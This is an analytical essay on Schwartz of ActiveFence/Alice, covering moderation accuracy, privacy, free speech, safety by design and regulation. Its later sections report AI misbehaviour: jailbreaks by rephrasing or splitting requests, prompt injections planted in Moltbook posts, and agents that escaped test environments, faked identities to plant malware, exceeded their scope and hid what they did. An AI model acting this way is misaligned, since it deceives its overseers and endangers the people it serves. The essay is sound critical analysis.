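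False positives are a bigger problem than they sound, because a system that checks everything checks mostly harmless posts. In a guide for trust-and-safety leaders, ActiveFence explains recall, the share of harmful posts that a system catches, and precision, the share of flagged posts that really break the rules. Suppose a platform has a million posts, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter catches 900 of those and wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless posts, or 9,990. About 8% of the posts it flags are then harmful. Moderators who review the flagged posts have to spend time on the mistakes, and if the platform deletes flagged posts automatically, thousands of people lose posts that broke no rule.

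The guide, which Schwartz did not write, says that higher recall can bring more false positives. It also claims that AI informed by intelligence and context maximizes both precision and recall, but it gives no figures for either.

Searching forums outside a client's platform means less scrutiny of the client's users, but software still has to read their posts to find a match. In an article for ActiveFence, Schwartz acknowledged that trust-and-safety tools "inherently require access to sensitive user data". He recommended choosing a vendor with a strong security record. That reduces the risk of a leak, but it doesn't settle whether users agreed to let an outside company read their messages.

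### Who decides what counts as abuse?

The loudest complaint about free speech concerned an article by one of Schwartz's employees. Inbal Goldberger (2022) argued in *The solution to online abuse?*, published on the World Economic Forum's website, that AI and human experts together could detect abuse with "near-perfect precision". Abo Marq (2022) reported angry reactions in *World Economic Forum to Censor Online Abuse Sparks Outrage*, an article for the fact-checking site Misbar. One example of the criticism is *World Economic Forum Shares Censorship Plan For Online Abuse*, from the Daily Wire, a conservative American outlet.

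Both headlines attributed the idea to the Forum. The Forum added a note to the article saying that it was the author's opinion and that websites that routinely misrepresent content had been sharing it. The episode is good evidence that many people distrusted the idea, but it is not evidence either way on whether ActiveFence's tools were removing legitimate speech. The underlying disagreement was also real. Serrano (2025) wrote in *Protection vs. censorship*, a summary of two sessions at the Forum's meeting in Davos, that the need to preserve free expression made consensus on disinformation hard to reach.

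In a 2023 op-ed for Marine Corps Times, Schwartz proposed ways for the United States to help Balkan countries resist Russian propaganda about Ukraine. He thought blocking websites would stop only unsophisticated operators, so governments should also go after the companies that host the sites. He recommended imposing American sanctions on fake news outlets, spending more on detecting bots, and deleting the social media accounts of the Russian government, its lawmakers, affiliated media and paid influencers.

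A state broadcaster is fairly easy to identify, but with an influencer, someone has to establish that the person took the Kremlin's money and doesn't simply hold the opinion. Schwartz also wrote that many of the false stories about Ukraine circulating in America came from the American far right, which made them a domestic matter for US officials. He didn't explain what officials could do about these stories, given that American law protects most political speech, including much that is false.

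Schwartz described much Russian disinformation as crude and unconvincing, with bots creating an illusion of influence. If that is right, finding the bots would bring most of the benefit of countering it and would interfere least with what real people say.

ActiveFence's clients set their own rules, so the company did not formally decide what anyone could post, but it still had considerable influence. It helped some customers write their policies before they had any users, and it supplied the same intelligence to many platforms, so one mistaken label could affect a person on several services. Schwartz's answer to Garbo was a transparent process with quality checks and as little bias as possible. He also said there were "no alternative truths". That principle is enough for images of child abuse, but the two sides in a political dispute often disagree about what is true.

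### Context and keywords

In June 2022, Schwartz said in CTech's *Context is King for ActiveFence when fighting bad content online* that it was progress for the industry even to mention context "instead of filtering for keywords". Software had to handle differences in age and regional dialect, as well as dog whistles, phrases that sound ordinary to most people but have a second meaning for a particular group. ActiveFence followed bad actors' conversations in real time in the places where they shared their content. This is a sensible way to learn dog whistles, since the second meaning isn't clear from the words alone.

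The message "I know where you live" is harmless from a friend offering to drop off a cake tin she borrowed, but it is a threat from a stranger who has just lost an argument in an online game. To tell the two apart, software needs the earlier messages and some idea of whether the people know each other.

Footage that an attacker posts to celebrate can be evidence when a journalist posts the same footage. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Schwartz told Bloomberg that TikTok had played a mostly positive role, because people would not otherwise have believed the scale of the event.

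Schwartz is right about keywords, but using context makes the privacy problem worse. A keyword filter needs only one message, whereas a system that can interpret the cake tin has to process the conversation and may need the users' ages. Human judgment is also still necessary. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* hypothesizes that automation will leave people with fewer but more consequential decisions, as work that depends on judgment and context grows.

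### Safety before launch

"Safety by design" means putting protections into a product while designing it. A dating app, for example, can easily decide before launch that strangers can't send each other photos. Taking the feature away from a million users is much harder, especially if the company has promised its investors more messages per user. Schwartz told Garbo that platforms should treat trust and safety as infrastructure they need to operate, like cloud computing.

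Schwartz had modest evidence for the idea. In the previous year, ActiveFence had worked with two customers before they launched. It had more such customers in the current year, but he said it was too soon to know how the idea would work out. He also applied the idea to moderators, who he said should see as little harmful material as possible and never have to review the same item twice.

He extended the argument to AI in May 2023. Alice's *Generative AI Safety by Design Framework* (2023) now appears without a byline, but ActiveFence's author page for Schwartz lists it among his articles. It has four parts:

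- Developers should keep misinformation, bias and deliberately planted material out of training data.
- They should guard against manipulated prompts.
- They should examine a model's output as carefully as a platform examines posts by people.
- They should have experts red-team the system.

Later that month, ActiveFence's *Ensuring Generative AI Safety by Design* (2023) announced research into hidden communities that were using generative AI for child sexual abuse material, disinformation, fraud and extremism. Schwartz's first concern was that these communities could now "accelerate and amplify their operations".

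Schwartz wrote that the framework was not a complete solution. Its advice on output comes from social media and suits chatbots best. An agent can delete the wrong files while writing polite messages, and a filter that checks only the messages will miss the deletion. By 2026, Schwartz had shifted his emphasis toward the systems themselves. Ynet paraphrased him as saying that companies must make the systems that generate and run online services resilient from the outset, and can't focus only on moderating content after it appears.

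Testing before release misses problems the testers didn't think of. Schwartz seems to accept this, since he told Globes that developers can earn trust only if they stress-test models and agents "every day".

### Build or buy?

Schwartz thinks most platforms should buy their safety tools rather than build them. ActiveFence's *Build vs. Buy* (2024) is unsigned, but it is the first half of a two-part series whose second half carries his name. It makes an exception for giants such as Facebook and Amazon, which have the money to build their own tools, have unusual needs, and can keep their users' data away from outside vendors by working in-house. A mid-size company would have to hire data scientists, security specialists and people who understand the law, then wait months for a first version.

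Schwartz's argument is stronger on maintenance, which never ends because abusers change their methods and governments change the rules. He told Garbo that companies with their own software had to call in data scientists to change the algorithms whenever they changed a policy. Hiring more moderators wasn't a good alternative, because they were hard to train and often left.

The signed second part lists five considerations for companies deciding whether to build safety software or buy it: whether safety is their core business, whether they can trust a vendor with their data, what resources they have, what expertise they have, and what the consequences of a failure would be. All five recommendations favor an outside product, and the article ends with an invitation to look at ActiveFence's ActiveOS. The first part is more balanced and includes a hybrid option, in which a company buys a general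 tool and writes its own software for anything unusual. Even companies as large as Meta and Amazon seem to do this, since Alice says it helps protect their users.

Schwartz partly answered the objection about price in June 2023, when he announced ActiveOS as a free moderation platform. Even a free tool takes work to install and to replace later. The case for buying is still reasonable for a company with a few engineers and users in thirty countries, but that company should also get advice from someone who has no product to sell.

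### Regulation

Schwartz's statements on regulation vary. In the Garbo interview he had "no question" that regulation was making platforms adopt safety technology. In the May 2023 framework he called local regulation of AI "futile" and a slowdown in development "improbable", and proposed that the industry agree on its own rules. His op-ed asking for sanctions appeared the day after the framework.

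These views are compatible if he believes governments can punish a particular propagandist but can't steer a technology. But "futile" was too strong, because by his own account laws were already changing what platforms bought. In 2026, according to The Next Web, fifteen American states demanded records of an incident involving an AI agent, and OpenAI later rewrote its safety rules. This doesn't prove that the states caused the change, but it suggests that local pressure can matter.

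In October 2025 he supported a bill in the US Senate, the Protecting America from Cyber Threats Act. According to Alice (2025), it would restore legal protections, which had expired that September, for companies that voluntarily share information about cyberattacks with the government. His support is consistent with his earlier views on AI, because the bill protects voluntary sharing and doesn't restrict what developers build.

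### "Infinite ways to break an AI"

Schwartz's best-known claim about AI, from the August 2026 funding announcement (Alice, 2026), is that "There are infinite ways to break an AI". This is close to literally true, since people can always find another way to reword a forbidden request. But defenders don't need a separate fix for each version. If a thousand prompts rely on the same pretext, one good fix may stop most of them.

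Persistence is a more serious problem than variety. If a model blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and attackers can learn from each refusal, which may improve their odds.

Alice supports its case with the International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts. Its announcement cites the report's findings that even well-defended models "can still be broken at a high rate" and that new attacks emerge faster than defenses. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, the report also says that attacks have become harder, which Alice leaves out, though users can still succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Together, these findings support a weaker version of Schwartz's claim, in which defenses are improving but a determined attacker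 still gets through.

He also said, "We are very quickly democratizing capabilities before we've democratized the defenses." Far more people can now use a powerful model than know how to secure one. His argument is most convincing for a small business that connects an agent to its customer records without having a security team. It is less convincing for the models themselves, because when a lab makes its model harder to attack, every customer benefits. Alice later gave away some of its own material for testing AI models, in seven open datasets announced on 1 December 2026 as part of a project by Nvidia and partners.

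### Moltbook and autonomous agents

Schwartz had commented on agents in an interview earlier in the year, when Moltbook became popular. Nolan (2026), in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots*, described it as a site where AI agents post and humans watch. Some of the agents appeared to invent religions and write manifestos against humanity. According to Alice's paraphrase of the interview, Schwartz said his only worry was responsible AI, because agents were very easy to manipulate.

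Events at Moltbook partly support this. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at the security company Wiz found they could pose as any agent on the site and edit any post. This would have let an attacker plant prompt injections in posts that many agents were reading. But it was an ordinary website flaw, and doesn't by itself show that the agents were easy to manipulate.

The strange posts are weaker evidence, because an agent that writes a manifesto at its owner's request is following instructions. LLRX's *Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) attributes many of the viral moments to people who deliberately gave their agents provocative prompts.

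By August, agents built by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had left their testing environments and reached outside organizations, The Next Web reported, and one had faked identities to plant malware during safety evaluations. Schwartz, whose company sells defenses against such incidents, told Bloomberg he blamed the recent attacks on human error and inadequate guardrails, not machine autonomy. He didn't expect "models running around and hacking people anytime soon", but said the industry had to take the incidents very seriously.

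It is also incomplete, because human error can explain how an agent got out of a badly sealed test but not what the agent did next. METR's public catalog contains dozens of incidents in which agents went beyond their assigned scope and in some cases tried to hide what they had done. Better guardrails might have stopped those agents, but that wouldn't explain their behavior. The catalog can't show how common such behavior is, because it doesn't count the times when agents did as they were told. Concealment also doesn't prove that an agent has lasting goals of its own, since training that rewards work for looking finished could also teach a model to hide its shortcuts.

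The Bloomberg remark is the closest Schwartz comes to discussing AI systems that pursue their own goals. His prediction there covers only "anytime soon," so it's unclear what he expects later. The 2023 framework and the 2026 announcement don't discuss such systems or the possibility of a global catastrophe caused by AI.
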